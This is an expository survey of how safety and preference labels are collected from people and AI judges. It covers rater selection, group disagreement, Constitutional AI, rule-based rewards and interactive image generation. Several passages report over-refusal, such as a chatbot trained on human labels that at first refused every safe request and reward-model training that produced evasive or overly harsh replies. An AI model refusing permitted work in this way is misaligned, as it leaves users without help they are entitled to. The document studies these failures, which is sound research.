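In *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) removed 19 of the 123 people who rated chatbot conversations because their work was poor. Warning signs included finishing suspiciously fast and giving every conversation the same label.

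Such checks can also flag careful raters. In *Whose View of Safety?*, Rastogi, Teh and colleagues (2025) mixed five harmless pictures, such as a photo of an Irish dog, into a task about harmful generated images. Someone who marks everything as harmless passes this test, so the researchers also flagged raters who had chosen "not harmful" more than 35 times in about 55 pictures. A careful rater who rarely takes offence could do the same, so they looked at each flagged rater's comments and timing before deciding whether to discard that rater's work.

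Agreement with the majority is a worse test of how carefully people work, because it would count against all three members of the religion in the example. Entry tests that require applicants to match the researchers' answers, such as the Safe RLHF project's, may also exclude people with different values.

To find out whether a rule is unclear, a team can rewrite it and ask the same people again. Suppose the rule forbids "mocking a religion", and some raters think this includes jokes about customs while others think it covers only insults to believers. If they agree after the team specifies which meaning it intends, the wording was probably the problem. But as *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* points out, clarifying a rule often means taking a side. If the new rule permits jokes about customs, the three members may follow it and label the joke safe without changing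 their minds, and the data would no longer show the disagreement.

Some raters lack the knowledge to judge whether something is safe. Rastogi and colleagues let raters answer "unsure" and give missing cultural context as the reason. That answer is more useful than a guess.

### Choosing raters and how many to ask

A random sample of ten people has about a 60% chance of containing nobody from a group that makes up 5% of the population. Researchers who want to compare groups therefore recruit similar numbers from each. If they also want an estimate for the whole population, they can give the smaller groups less weight afterwards.

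For DICES, Aroyo and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of raters in each of 12 combinations of age and ethnicity, but didn't quite achieve this. Of the 104 raters left after the quality check, 49 belonged to Generation Z.

For their image dataset, DIVE, Rastogi and colleagues recruited 23 to 25 people from each of 30 combinations of gender, age and ethnicity. The categories were still broad, with "East Asian" including Middle Eastern raters. Everyone lived in the US or the UK, spoke fluent English and had agreed in advance to see harmful content. It would be wrong to show such images to people who hadn't agreed, but requiring agreement probably excludes the people most disturbed by them.

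Most projects collect only three to five ratings per item. If 40% of the population would call an item unsafe, a random sample of ten raters estimates that share to within about 30 percentage points, and a sample of 100 estimates it to within about 10.

The number of raters needed per item depends on what the ratings are for. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) finds that 20 raters per item give a reasonably reliable estimate of how polarised groups are, with little benefit from more. In simulations for *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024), a test with 1,000 items needed at least 25 raters per item to detect a difference between two models on one measure of error. That is 25,000 ratings, which would cost $7,500 at 30 cents each.

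*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) also accounts for how each rater behaves across items, and on the same measure the best number for DICES rises from 40 to 100. A likely reason is that a strict rater tends to be strict on every item, so averaging out that strictness takes more raters rather than more items per rater.

A team that can't afford this could start with five raters from different groups and add more for the items they disagree on. If the first five all come from one group, they may agree on an item that another group would find harmful, and the team won't add more raters to check it.

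### How far groups differ

DICES consists mainly of conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. In its most detailed part, every rater judged the same 350 conversations on 16 safety questions, and a "yes" to any question made the verdict "unsafe". About 60% of the verdicts were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure". Aroyo and colleagues found that ethnicity, age and gender didn't matter equally, but they say they couldn't fully separate sincere differences from noise.

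DIVE shows the size of these differences more clearly. Its 637 raters scored 1,000 generated pictures, with their prompts, for harm to themselves and to others. Overall agreement was 0.24, on a scale like Cohen's kappa. A randomly chosen Black rater had a 0.57 probability of giving a higher score for personal harm than a randomly chosen White rater, where 0.50 would mean no difference. The probability was 0.55 for women compared with men, and 0.503 for Generation Z compared with people aged 44 and over. The generational difference was statistically significant only because there were so many ratings. The gaps were smaller when raters estimated how harmful others would find a picture.

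A rater's group is therefore a weak predictor of how she will judge any one picture. Combinations of traits were sometimes more informative. Generation Z raters agreed with one another only 1.04 times as much as with everyone else, but for Black raters of that generation the ratio was 1.39.

Small average differences can still change labels. Rastogi and colleagues drew five ratings from one group and five from everyone else 100 times, and averaged each set. Of the 450 pictures in the bias category, the South Asian, Latinx and Black groups each flagged 24 to 28 that the remaining raters passed. Some of these disagreements may be due to chance. Each ethnic group supplied only about six ratings per picture, so the repeated draws mostly returned the same people's ratings.

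### When one group chooses for everyone

In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, a broader study of preferences, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) had 1,500 people from 75 countries talk to 21 language models, often about controversial subjects, and rate the answers on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect".

The researchers then simulated what happens when a small group picks one model for everybody. They drew groups of 10 to 100 Americans, let each group choose the model it rated highest on average, and calculated how well that model suited other people. Smaller groups were more likely to make a poor choice for the population. Groups of 100 men also chose models that suited the population less well than those chosen by representative groups of 100.

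Groups of 100 white people tended to do better than representative groups for the population as a whole, but worse for people who weren't white, which an overall average would hide. Even the most popular model in the US had only a 45% chance of being someone's favourite when shown with three others, so any single choice leaves most people with a model they wouldn't have picked.

### Answers that are too alike

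Recruiting a varied group achieves little if the answers they compare all reflect the same values. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose between four answers to everyday requests, and the researchers had selected three of the four to reflect different values. For example, someone grieving might want an answer that draws on religious faith, or a secular one.

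People's preferences were divided in every country, but the English answers of 21 language models consistently leaned towards secular values and self-expression, and covered only 41% of those preferences. When a model wrote four answers independently, at least one reflected traditional values in 15% of cases. This rose to 60% when the model was asked to write four answers together and give them diverse values.

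Models trained on the more varied answers learned the intended values much better. This shows that varied answers make such preferences easier to learn. It doesn't show that people liked the trained models more, because GPT-4o both chose the preferred answers and judged the results.

Zhang and colleagues used the method to build Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people. For 2,582 prompts, at least ten people judged the same set of answers, so the dataset shows where people disagree. HH-RLHF and PRISM have only one annotator per prompt.

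### When principles conflict or give no answer

Written principles limit a labeller's freedom but don't remove it. Buyl and colleagues call the remaining freedom alignment discretion, by analogy with the discretion judges have in applying the law. They had GPT-4o apply 21 principles to pairs of answers, and checked for choices that no principle supported only on pairs where the principles agreed. On the other pairs, the principles favour different answers (conflict) or none favours either answer (indifference), so labellers have to use their discretion.

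If someone asks how much of a medicine to take, the principle "be helpful" may favour an answer that gives a dose, while "refer to experts" may favour one that recommends a doctor. The labeller has to decide which principle matters more. Conflicts like this occurred in 15 to 20% of pairs in the two safety datasets, HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF.

Buyl and colleagues count how often labellers favour each principle over each of the others when the two conflict. They then give every principle a weight, using the formula that links scores to choices in a reward model. If labellers favour "reject cruelty" over "be helpful" in 40 of 50 conflicts, its weight should be about 1.4 higher.

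In the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, labellers gave the most weight to rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty. Being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech ranked near the bottom. No principle took priority in every conflict. The weights describe the labellers only as a group, since the dataset doesn't record who gave which label.

The researchers also compared these priorities with those of models. Of the 210 possible pairs of the 21 principles, a reward model trained on the labels put about 30 (14%) in the opposite order to the labellers. GPT-4o reversed 35%, and a small Llama 3 chatbot trained with a reward model reversed 71%, more than the roughly 50% expected from a random order.

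Buyl and colleagues take this as a sign that labellers' priorities may not carry over from the reward model to the chatbot. The evidence for that is weak, because they asked the chatbot to choose between answers, but the training had changed how it writes them. The chatbot had also already reversed 69% before the training. Every figure also depends on how GPT-4o interpreted each principle.

### Ways to combine judgements

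Majority voting works well when a question has a right answer and raters make independent mistakes. If each of five raters is right 80% of the time, the majority is right 94% of the time. The joke about the religious custom raises a different kind of question. A vote treats the three members' view as an error, and if they are always outnumbered, they can be outvoted on every item that concerns them.

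Developers can instead keep the distribution of ratings and train a model to predict what share of people would object, such as 40%. A children's app could then block anything above 20%, while a satire site might allow up to 60%. But someone still has to choose those limits, and 40% could mean every member of one religion or some people from every group.

Software that predicts each group's ratings separately preserves that information, and could send the joke for review because everyone in one group would object. With many groups, false alarms add up, as they can with TikTok's 17 questions about each video.

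A more basic objection is that people in a group don't share one opinion. When Rastogi and colleagues told a small Google model to rate pictures as a member of a particular group would, the correlation with that group's ratings rose from 0.02 to 0.23, which is still weak. Predicting what a user finds harmful from her ethnicity would often be wrong and would stereotype her. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* instead models each annotator's implicit rules from her earlier labels. This avoids the stereotype but presumably needs many labels per person.

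Discussion can change people's minds for good reasons. A member of the religion might explain that the joke repeats a slander once used to justify violence, which the other raters didn't know. Kirk and colleagues note that deliberation may lead to different results from asking people one at a time. But three people who disagree with seven others may give in without being persuaded, and there are too many labels to discuss each one. Discussion is more practical for writing a rule about a whole category of jokes. Collecting private ratings before and after a discussion would show how many people changed their answer, but not whether they were persuaded or pressured.

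### Questions that a vote can't settle

Some safety questions have answers that don't depend on what raters think. A dose of medicine can be lethal even if ten people vote that it is safe. Legal rights are another reason not to rely on a poll, since they exist partly to protect minorities from majority decisions.

DICES shows how much this choice can matter. The expert label differed from the raters' majority on 34% of the 350 conversations. The expert label was "unsafe" and the majority's "safe" in 30% of conversations, and the reverse was true in 4%. A majority vote would therefore have passed about 105 conversations that the experts considered unsafe. Aroyo and colleagues had no independent test of who was correct, and the experts belonged to the in-house team that writes the rating guidelines, so these figures don't prove that the experts were right.

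For DIVE, Rastogi and colleagues deliberately selected pictures that divided opinion and left out most of those that everyone considered unsafe. By majority vote, the trained safety raters flagged only 24% of the selected pictures, compared with about 53% in the original collection. They also missed many cases of bias that the wider group of raters found harmful. These results show that trained raters can miss harm in disputed cases, but they are weak evidence of how lenient those raters are in ordinary ones.

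Experts also disagree. *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026) examines how experts judge AI safety in mental health and traces their disagreements to different professional frameworks and norms. The choice of expert can therefore affect which framework and norms are used to judge safety.

The law has procedures for such disagreements. Judges must also weigh competing principles, as Buyl and colleagues point out, but they work within a system of precedent and review. Nobody can review the reasoning behind a preference label in the same way. Laws also differ between countries, and an answer can be legal and still do harm.

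It often helps to split a safety question into parts before deciding whom to ask about each. If a user with diabetes wants advice on a religious fast, a doctor can judge whether the suggested schedule is dangerous, and people who keep the fast can judge whether the answer respects it.

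## Replacing some safety labels with written rules and AI judges

A model can also answer some parts of a safety question. Developers write rules, and an AI judge (a model that gives labels or preferences in place of a person) applies them to every answer. People then give far fewer labels, but each decision they make affects more of the data, so one badly worded rule can lead the judge to mislabel thousands of answers.

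### One answer judged in two ways

Suppose a distressed user in Ireland asks a chatbot about ways to hurt themselves. Answer A acknowledges how they feel, declines to describe any method and gives the number of an American crisis line. Answer B says only "I can't help with that." A labeller asked to pick the safer answer will probably choose A. Her label won't show that the phone number is no use in Ireland, because preference labels don't record what is wrong with the chosen answer.

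*Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) reports that some annotators in an OpenAI experiment favoured answers with an American suicide hotline number, which wouldn't have helped users in other regions.

The table applies four rules to these answers and to a third, C, which is warm and gives an Irish number but also describes a method.

| Rule | A | B | C |
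|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledges the user's feelings | Yes | No | Yes |
| Describes no method | Yes | Yes | No |
| Doesn't judge the user | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Offers help the user can reach | No | No | Yes |

The fourth rule catches the useless phone number, which the preference label missed. But if all the rules count equally, A and C tie at three out of four even though C is dangerous, so someone has to decide that the second rule outranks the others. The rules also cover only what their writers thought of. Without the fourth one, the phone number would go unnoticed again.

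### From rules to labels

A team that wants to use an AI judge can work in this order:

1. Write the rules, with examples of answers that pass and fail, and decide which rule wins in a conflict.
2. Have people label a few hundred answers under these rules without seeing the judge's verdicts. Use some of these labels to improve the judge's instructions and hold back the rest.
3. Compare the judge with people on the held-back answers, one rule at a time.
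4. Let the judge label the remaining answers. Send people the ones where it is unsure, where rules conflict or where a mistake could do serious harm, plus a random sample of its confident verdicts.
5. Revise the rules where disagreements cluster, and test the judge again on newly labelled answers.

The alternative annotator test can help with the third step, but several judges may pass it. To choose between them, Calderon and colleagues leave out each annotator in turn and calculate how often the judge matches the remaining annotators at least as well as that person does. They then average these shares. Shares of 0.9 and 0.6 might both count as a win against one person, but the average reflects the difference. For high-stakes uses, they suggest requiring a judge to win against more than half of the annotators. In their experiments, adding labelled examples to the instructions generally improved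 the judges, but step-by-step reasoning and combining several answers didn't bring similar benefits.

### Constitutional AI

Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* was an early attempt to make a chatbot harmless without human labels of harm. The researchers wrote 16 principles. One is to choose the response that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give.

Training began with a chatbot that had learned only to be helpful. It answered prompts designed to draw out harmful content. For each prompt, it criticised and rewrote its answer four times, each time using a principle drawn at random. A fresh model then trained on the rewritten answers.

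Next, that model wrote pairs of answers to harmful prompts. An AI judge received each pair with one of the principles and estimated the probability that each answer was the better one. A reward model was trained on these probabilities, so a 70% preference counted as 70%, not 100%. The training data contained 182,831 of these comparisons and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, so people still supplied 43% of the total. People had also written 42,496 of the harmful prompts.

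When the judge reasoned step by step before answering, its probabilities were nearly always close to 0 or 1, so the researchers limited them to between 40 and 60%. In the formula linking scores to choices, a 99% target requires a gap of about 4.6 points between two answers' scores, while a 60% target requires only 0.4. Without the limit, the chatbot learned to give more extreme responses.

Crowdworkers judged the finished chatbot less harmful than one trained on human labels of harm, and it was almost never evasive. However, the workers' instructions had changed between the two projects. In the older one, workers picked the more harmless answer, which probably rewarded replies like "I can't answer that". In the new evaluation, they had to prefer answers that explained their objections when both were equally harmless. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the new instructions rather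 than the AI judge.

Too much training made the chatbot overly harsh, or led it to tell users they were "valid, valued, and cared for" whatever they had asked. Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help. People helped by reading the answers and noticing a habit that the reward model had failed to penalise.

### Rule-based rewards

A principle such as "choose the less harmful answer" leaves an AI judge a lot of discretion, similar to what Buyl and colleagues found in human labelling. Mu and colleagues wanted more control over when and how a chatbot refuses. They split OpenAI's example policy into yes-or-no statements, such as "the response contains a short apology" or "the response contains judgmental language". They then wrote rules that classify combinations of these statements as ideal, less good or unacceptable for each type of request.

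A grader model estimates the probability that each statement is true of an answer. During training, software adds these probabilities, each multiplied by a weight, to the score from an ordinary reward model for helpfulness:

total reward = helpfulness score + w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …,

where φ₁ is the probability of the first statement and w₁ its weight. The software fits the weights on sets of model-written answers whose correct order follows from the rules. The penalty for each pair is

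max(0, 1 + total reward of the worse answer − total reward of the better answer),

so it disappears once the better answer leads by at least one point.

As an illustration, suppose the helpfulness model gives a dangerous answer 3 points and a polite refusal 1. The penalty is then 1 + 3 − 1 = 3. Now suppose "refuses" has a weight of 2 and "complies" a weight of −2. If the grader assigns 95% probability to each true statement and 5% to each false one, the refusal gains 1.8 points and the dangerous answer loses 1.8. The refusal then has 2.8 points and the dangerous answer 1.2, so the penalty is zero.

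The researchers labelled 518 answers by hand to develop the grader, using 351 to tune its instructions and 167 as a test set. The largest grader judged 94% of the statements correctly, while the smallest got 44% right, which is worse than random guessing. The test set contains only 44 answers to requests that call for a firm refusal, too few to reveal rare mistakes.

To evaluate the chatbots, members of the research team judged their answers without knowing which model had written them.

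| Safety training | Answers without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| None (helpfulness only) | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human safety labels | 100.0% | 84.7% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Mu and colleagues combine the two columns into an F1 score, which is 97.1 for the rules and 91.7 for the human labels. F1 weights the columns equally, so a developer who considers one unsafe answer worse than several needless refusals might still choose the human labels.

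The chatbot trained on human labels at first refused every safe request in the evaluation. Annotators had collected four answers per prompt, but only a third of the safe prompts had a low-ranked refusal among their answers, so the reward model learned little about needless refusals. The researchers added such refusals by hand and trained again, and the table shows results for the retrained version. Its remaining caution may therefore come partly from which answers the annotators compared, and less from how they judged them.

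Changing a rule takes effect on all the data immediately, whereas changing the instructions for human labellers may require new labels. The method suits behaviour that can be broken down into clear statements, and Mu and colleagues expect it to be harder to use for something like the quality of an essay. They also warn that replacing people with a model reduces human supervision and can magnify the model's biases, and they suggest using the method alongside human data.

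### What the companies did next

Later work at the same companies puts more of the policy in writing. For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, had models generate examples of each, and trained filters on them. People then spent more than 3,000 hours trying to get past the filters. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, gives detailed reasons for its principles. The company says Claude uses the constitution to write training data and rank possible answers.

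OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in October 2025, classifies content according to a policy the developer writes, and the developer can change that policy without retraining the model. OpenAI acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of high-quality labels can still do better. Human labels are therefore still worth paying for when a policy is stable and covers many similar cases, while classifying directly from a written policy is more convenient when the policy is new or changing.

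### Choosing rules for each pair

A long list of rules creates a new problem, because most of them won't matter for any given answer. Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Data-adaptive Safety Rules for Training Reward Models*, present RuleAdapter, a small model that picks five rules out of 100 for each pair of answers. GPT-4 wrote the rules, and software removed near-duplicates. To create training examples for RuleAdapter, a larger model scored answers from 0 to 1 under every rule. The best rules for a pair are those with the highest total of

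|score of A − score of B| + γ × relevance to the prompt,

where γ sets how much relevance counts. Once RuleAdapter has picked five rules, the larger model scores both answers under them, and the answer with the higher average becomes the preferred one.

Choosing rules by how much two answers' scores differ helps to rank the answers, but it can miss a danger they share. If both answers explain how to dump wastewater illegally, both score close to 0 on a rule about legal business practices. Because the scores barely differ, RuleAdapter may leave out that rule even though both answers break it.

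Li and colleagues used the method to relabel pairs from HH-RLHF and compared reward models trained on the new labels with those trained on the original human labels. They tested the models on the safety part of RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs with a known correct choice. With 5,000 training pairs, training on the new labels gave a score of 93.7%, compared with 91.2% for the human labels.

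That gain comes entirely from requests a chatbot should refuse. On questions that only sound dangerous and should be answered, the score was lower with the new labels (89.6% against 94.0%). Two thirds of the 740 test pairs reward a refusal, so the overall score favours caution. If both kinds of request counted equally, the lead would shrink from 2.5 points to about 0.8. The new labels agree better with this benchmark, but nobody checked them by hand, so the result can't show whether they are closer to what people want.

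In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu and colleagues compared 31 open reward models and found that an increase in RewardBench score from about 80 to over 90 didn't reliably come with better results on seven newer benchmarks.

### Deciding which pairs people should label

A team can also decide, for each pair, whether a human or a model should label it. In *Hybrid Preferences* (2024), Miranda, Wang and colleagues collected about 10,000 pairs with both human and model labels and trained reward models on different mixtures of the two. They then trained another model to predict how well a mixture would work, and used its predictions to search for the most promising one. The chosen mixtures did better than human or model labels alone. Human labels helped most on prompts with moderate safety concerns or moderate complexity, perhaps because models already handle the blatant cases well.

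Liu and colleagues direct human work towards the reward model's mistakes. The first stage of their project ran through eight rounds:

1. A reward model trains on pairs labelled by models, and the researchers test it on pairs labelled by people.
2. For each human-labelled pair, software looks for similar unlabelled ones. If the reward model gave the human choice a probability p of 50% or less, it fetches eight. Otherwise it fetches 8 × (1 − p), rounded up, which is three at 70% and one at 90%.
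3. Several language models label the new pairs, with similar human-labelled pairs as examples in their instructions.

In the second stage, the reward model and another trained only on human-verified pairs helped filter tens of millions more pairs. The final training set contained 26 million of the 40 million pairs collected. People worked only on the much smaller first stage, so at most 2.5% of the whole collection has a human label from this project. The best model trained on the 26 million pairs averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which was almost nine times as large.

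The human contribution was small but seems to have mattered a lot. In a test of the first round, filtering by language models alone raised the average score by 0.1 points, while human curation raised it by 2.3. Adding human-labelled examples to the language models' instructions gained 0.9 points over leaving them out.

Annotators produced these "human" labels with help from AI. When they saw only the conversation and the two answers, their labels improved the reward model by 0.4 points. When they also had written guidelines for each pair, search engines and AI assistants, the gain was 3.2 points. The protocol forbade annotators to rely entirely on an assistant, and they remained responsible for the decision. But the experiment doesn't show how often an assistant's suggestion anchored their judgment.

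### Giving confident labels more weight

Even a very small model can label preferences if training takes its confidence into account. Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026), in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, trained small models on the human labels for 30% of a dataset and had them label the other 70%. A larger model then trained on the new labels with direct preference optimization, with the penalty for each pair multiplied by

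weight = 2 × σ(score of the preferred answer − score of the other) − 1,

where σ is the logistic function. A pair with equal scores has no effect on training. A lead of one point gives a weight of 0.46, and a lead of three points 0.91.

On the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, this approach beat training on all the human labels by 3.7 percentage points for one pair of small and large models and by 6.3 for another. On the full dataset, it was 2.0 points worse for the first pair and 2.5 better for the second. The researchers also report that 20% of the human labels were enough to beat the full set, but only by 70.3% to 69.7%. They ran each experiment once.

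A reward model from Liu and colleagues' project judged these results, not people. The percentages show how often it scored the trained model's answer above the answer from before preference training. The small models matched the human labels on only 63 to 69% of pairs. That isn't necessarily bad, because labellers in the Safe RLHF project agreed with one another about as often, and a model trained on many people's labels may average out their individual mistakes. The results may instead reflect preferences that the small models and the scoring model share. A blind comparison by people would help to distinguish these explanations.

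The weighting has two drawbacks. When people disagree about a pair because of their values, the small model will probably give both items similar scores, so the pair will hardly affect training. The pairs that the small model confidently gets wrong will affect training the most.

### Constitutions for robots

Robots need rules about actions as well as words, because harmless-sounding words can describe a dangerous action. Putting a bottle on a shelf is fine unless the bottle contains bleach and a child can reach the shelf.

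In *Generating Robot Constitutions and Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025), Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind present ASIMOV, a benchmark that tests whether a model recognises such dangers. Models generated its situations from real images and hospital injury reports, which cover accidents that a person writing examples might not think of.

The researchers also had models write constitutions for robots from this material and then amend them. The amendments matter because simple rules are often too broad. For example, "never hand anyone a knife" would stop a robot from helping a cook, so the rule needs an exception for safely handing over a knife when someone asks for one.

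The benchmark's answers reflect people's views on which actions are desirable. With the best generated constitution, the model's verdicts matched those answers 84.3% of the time, more often than with constitutions written by people or with no constitution. About one verdict in six was still wrong by that standard. The average gives a needless refusal to pass the salt the same weight as a failure to notice bleach, so someone has to examine the mistakes individually before relying on the constitution.

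### Cheap labels and shared blind spots

An AI judge costs much less than a person, but its mistakes do more damage because it makes the same ones repeatedly, and a chatbot learns a repeated error more easily than scattered ones.

Suppose a team needs 100,000 comparisons, which cost $1 each from people or one cent each from an AI judge. Using the judge costs $1,000, and checking it against 2,000 human labels costs another $2,000, so the team saves $97,000. But suppose 500 of the comparisons involve distressed users outside the US, and the judge always picks the answer with the American hotline. Training on those 500 labels would then push the model towards the same mistake every time. If people labelled these comparisons instead, and a third of the labellers also picked the American hotline, about 167 labels would push the model towards the mistake and 333 would push it away.

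A random check would probably not reveal the problem. Only about ten of 2,000 randomly chosen comparisons would involve these users, so the overall agreement between the judge and people would fall by half a percentage point at most. The team would have to think of this group and test it separately. Adding a second judge may not help, since models often make the same mistakes.

An AI judge may have learned such habits from earlier human labels, even where nobody labels harm directly. In the version of Constitutional AI with step-by-step reasoning, the judge was a chatbot trained on human preferences for helpfulness. Afzali and colleagues' small models were trained on HH-RLHF, whose labels date from 2022 or earlier. If the labellers preferred evasive answers, the judge may keep favouring them long after the company has changed its instructions to labellers.

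Explicit rules can correct some of this. When Mu and colleagues started from a reward model trained on outdated safety labels, the chatbot refused too many safe requests. Adding rule-based rewards made it safer and reduced needless refusals by 10%. This worked because the researchers already knew about the problem and had a rule against it. To find problems it doesn't know about, a team needs new labels from people who follow the current rules and haven't seen the AI judge's ratings.

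## Making an image together with a model

An AI judge needs written rules, but people who want a picture often can't say in advance what would make it right. They notice what is wrong once they see an attempt, so they work with the model in turns, asking for an image, looking at it and correcting it.

### What a request leaves open

A request for "a dog on a bus" doesn't specify the breed, the lighting, the camera angle or the other passengers, so the image generator supplies them. In *I Prompt, it Generates, we Negotiate*, Guo, Nie and colleagues (2025) use "direct mappings" for the parts of a picture that follow the prompt and "visual augmentations" for the parts the model adds. In March 2025, they watched 15 people with little experience of making pictures use OpenAI's GPT-4o to tell stories in six to nine images.

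Some of the model's additions improved the story. One man described a dog waking from a dream, and the model drew the waking scenes in warm colours and the dream in cool ones, which he hadn't thought of. Other additions went against wishes participants hadn't stated. A banker wanted his first picture to show a whole ancient city from above, without people, but his prompt only asked for "the ancient city". The model drew a city tower, and people took up the centre of his pictures. A retired woman telling the story of a black puppy got a white one. Only one of the five prompts that Guo and colleagues quote from her mentions the puppy's colour. She was dissatisfied and struggled to reword the prompt, but said at the end that she was happy with the results overall.

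Explicit instructions can fail too. A participant asked for nine images in which a clock showed a time closer to midnight in each one. The model drew only seven, and the clock showed the same time in the first and the last. Newer models may well follow such instructions better, but they still have to fill in whatever the prompt leaves out.

### A session from start to finish

| Step | What the person decides | What the model fills in unasked |
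|---|---|---|
| Settle the aim | What the picture is for, who will see it and what it must contain | Nothing, if she does this before opening the tool |
| Explore directions | Which ideas to pursue | Which ideas are on offer |
| Generate | The wording of the prompt | Style, light, angle, faces and background |
| Point at what is wrong | Which part bothers her, and why | What a vague word such as "livelier" means |
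| Edit | What must change and what must stay | How the change looks, and sometimes changes elsewhere |
| Choose | Which version to keep | How the versions differ |
| Stop | Whether the picture meets the aim | Nothing, since most tools produce new versions for as long as she asks |

The middle steps usually repeat several times. It helps if the user writes down her aim before the model produces the first image, because it is hard to remember the original aim after seeing one.

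### Exploring before the first picture

A chatbot asked for a picture usually returns a finished one. People then tend to correct it instead of considering a different idea, a habit known as design fixation. In *Exploration vs. Fixation*, Wen, Phung and colleagues (2025) built HAICo, a system that separates exploring ideas from refining a picture.

HAICo starts with a grid of idea cards, each with a title, a thumbnail and a short description. HAICo instructs the language model to take ideas from distant subjects such as mythology, history and internet jokes. The user can edit the cards, add her own or ask for more, and she gets a full-size image only when she picks a card. To refine the image, she types what she wants to change, and HAICo turns the request into menus. For a poster with a cow, one menu had options to make the cow a friendly mascot, a playful coach or a tour guide. She can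 return to the ideas at any time without losing her work.

The researchers compared HAICo with ChatGPT, using OpenAI models for text and images in both. Twenty-four people, mostly from computing and none with formal training in art or design, made posters with each system on topics such as spending less time on phones. They explored an average of 2.88 ideas with HAICo and 2.04 with ChatGPT. Five raters, who didn't know which system had produced each poster, scored the HAICo posters 3.22 out of 5 for novelty and the ChatGPT posters 2.41. The researchers found no significant difference in how well the posters would promote the intended behaviour.

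Much of that novelty came from the model's ideas, and two participants felt that they were curating rather than creating. Two others felt more in control than with ChatGPT. The systems differed in many ways, so the study doesn't show how much the idea grid alone contributed. Wen and colleagues also acknowledge that if HAICo gives many people similar ideas, their posters may become more alike as a group, even if each one looks original.

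Participants wrote 1.56 refinement prompts per idea with HAICo and 2.94 with ChatGPT. One HAICo prompt can produce several versions through different menu choices, so the lower number doesn't prove that participants needed fewer images. They changed at least one preselected option in 74.8% of refinements. One participant asked for Mexican-style art and then chose "Aztec", an option the model had suggested.

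People can get part of this benefit in an ordinary chatbot by asking for several written ideas before asking for an image. A few participants did this in ChatGPT after using HAICo.

### Words, marks or both

Once there is a picture, the person has to explain what is wrong with it. Park, George and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Generative AI Image Refinement with Scribbles and Annotations*, compared three ways of doing this with 17 professional designers and 13 design students. Each participant tried all three:

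- typing an instruction after brushing over the area to change;
- drawing arrows, circles, sketches or handwritten notes on the picture;
- using either or both.

In all three, a language model first sorts the request into one of seven kinds of edit and writes an instruction for the image model. The language model can therefore misread an arrow before the image model generates anything. Some participants also typed what they had already drawn, to be safe.

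Participants rated how well each method supported editing over several steps, on a scale from 1 to 7. Text scored 4.8, marks 5.8 and the combination 6.2. When both were available, the choice depended on the edit:

| Edit | What participants used on their first attempt |
|---|---|
| Add an object | Text and marks together (27 of 30 people) |
| Change an object's shape | More text than for other edits, often a familiar name such as "double-decker bus" |
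| Add a pattern | Marks alone (18 people) or with text (12) |
| Copy a feature from another object | Mostly marks, typically arrows with a short label |
| Turn, resize or move an object | Mostly marks |

Marks work well for showing where something should go, and words for naming what it is. One participant would rather type "golden retriever" than draw one, because the model would draw the dog more accurately. Participants took an average of 16.9 seconds to specify a change of direction with marks and 30.3 seconds with text. These times exclude the wait for the new image, which was 10 to 15 seconds for most edits and about 45 seconds for added objects.

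The ratings measure only what people expected after a short trial, because each is an average over three statements beginning "I expect that". Nobody assessed the quality of the finished images. Participants used a mouse to select areas in the text condition and a pen to draw marks, so the device may explain part of the difference. All seven edits concerned single objects. The comparison didn't include changes to the whole picture, such as its lighting or overall style, and in interviews participants preferred text for these.

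### Taking turns or working at the same time

Generating an image takes time, and most HAICo participants used the wait to explore other ideas. *LACE* (Huang, Ning and Cheng, 2025) presents an extension for Adobe Photoshop that lets an artist keep editing the picture itself while the model works in the background. The extension generates suggestions from snapshots of the artist's canvas, and she imports any she likes as separate layers, which leaves her own work intact underneath. A setting determines how closely the suggestions follow her canvas.

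Twenty-one volunteers aged 20 to 27 tried three workflows for up to 15 minutes each. In one, the model started from scratch each time. In another, they took turns with the model and built on earlier results. In the third, they could work in parallel with the model and take turns if they wanted to. They rated the third workflow higher than both others for usability and for feeling that the picture was theirs.

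The benefit may not come from working in parallel. Huang and colleagues didn't test parallel work separately from the mixed workflow, and one participant credited the Photoshop layers, which let users keep parts of different images.

Preferences also depended on how clear an idea people had. For a pixel-art city, which many had no clear picture of, people preferred to take turns with the model and let it produce a starting point. For a gallery scene and an abstract image of joy, they preferred the mixed workflow. This pattern is tentative because the pilot was small, but it fits with a HAICo participant's comment that they would use plain ChatGPT when they already had a very specific idea. More help with exploring is most useful to people who don't yet know what they want.

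### Letting the model ask

A system can also ask about what the prompt left out. *Proactive Agents for Multi-Turn Text-to-Image Generation Under Uncertainty* (2024) describes agents from Google that turn a prompt into a "belief graph", which lists the things in the picture, their attributes and their relationships. On each turn, the agent can ask the user a question or show them the graph, then update the graph and the prompt from their response. Designers of these agents, like designers of robots that ask for help, have to weigh the benefit of an answer against the effort the user spends giving it.

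Wang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Twin Co-Adaptive Dialogue for Progressive Image Generation*, present Twin-Co, which decides when to ask by checking the picture. One model writes several captions for the image, and another measures how similar each caption is to the prompt. Then

ambiguity = 1 − average similarity.

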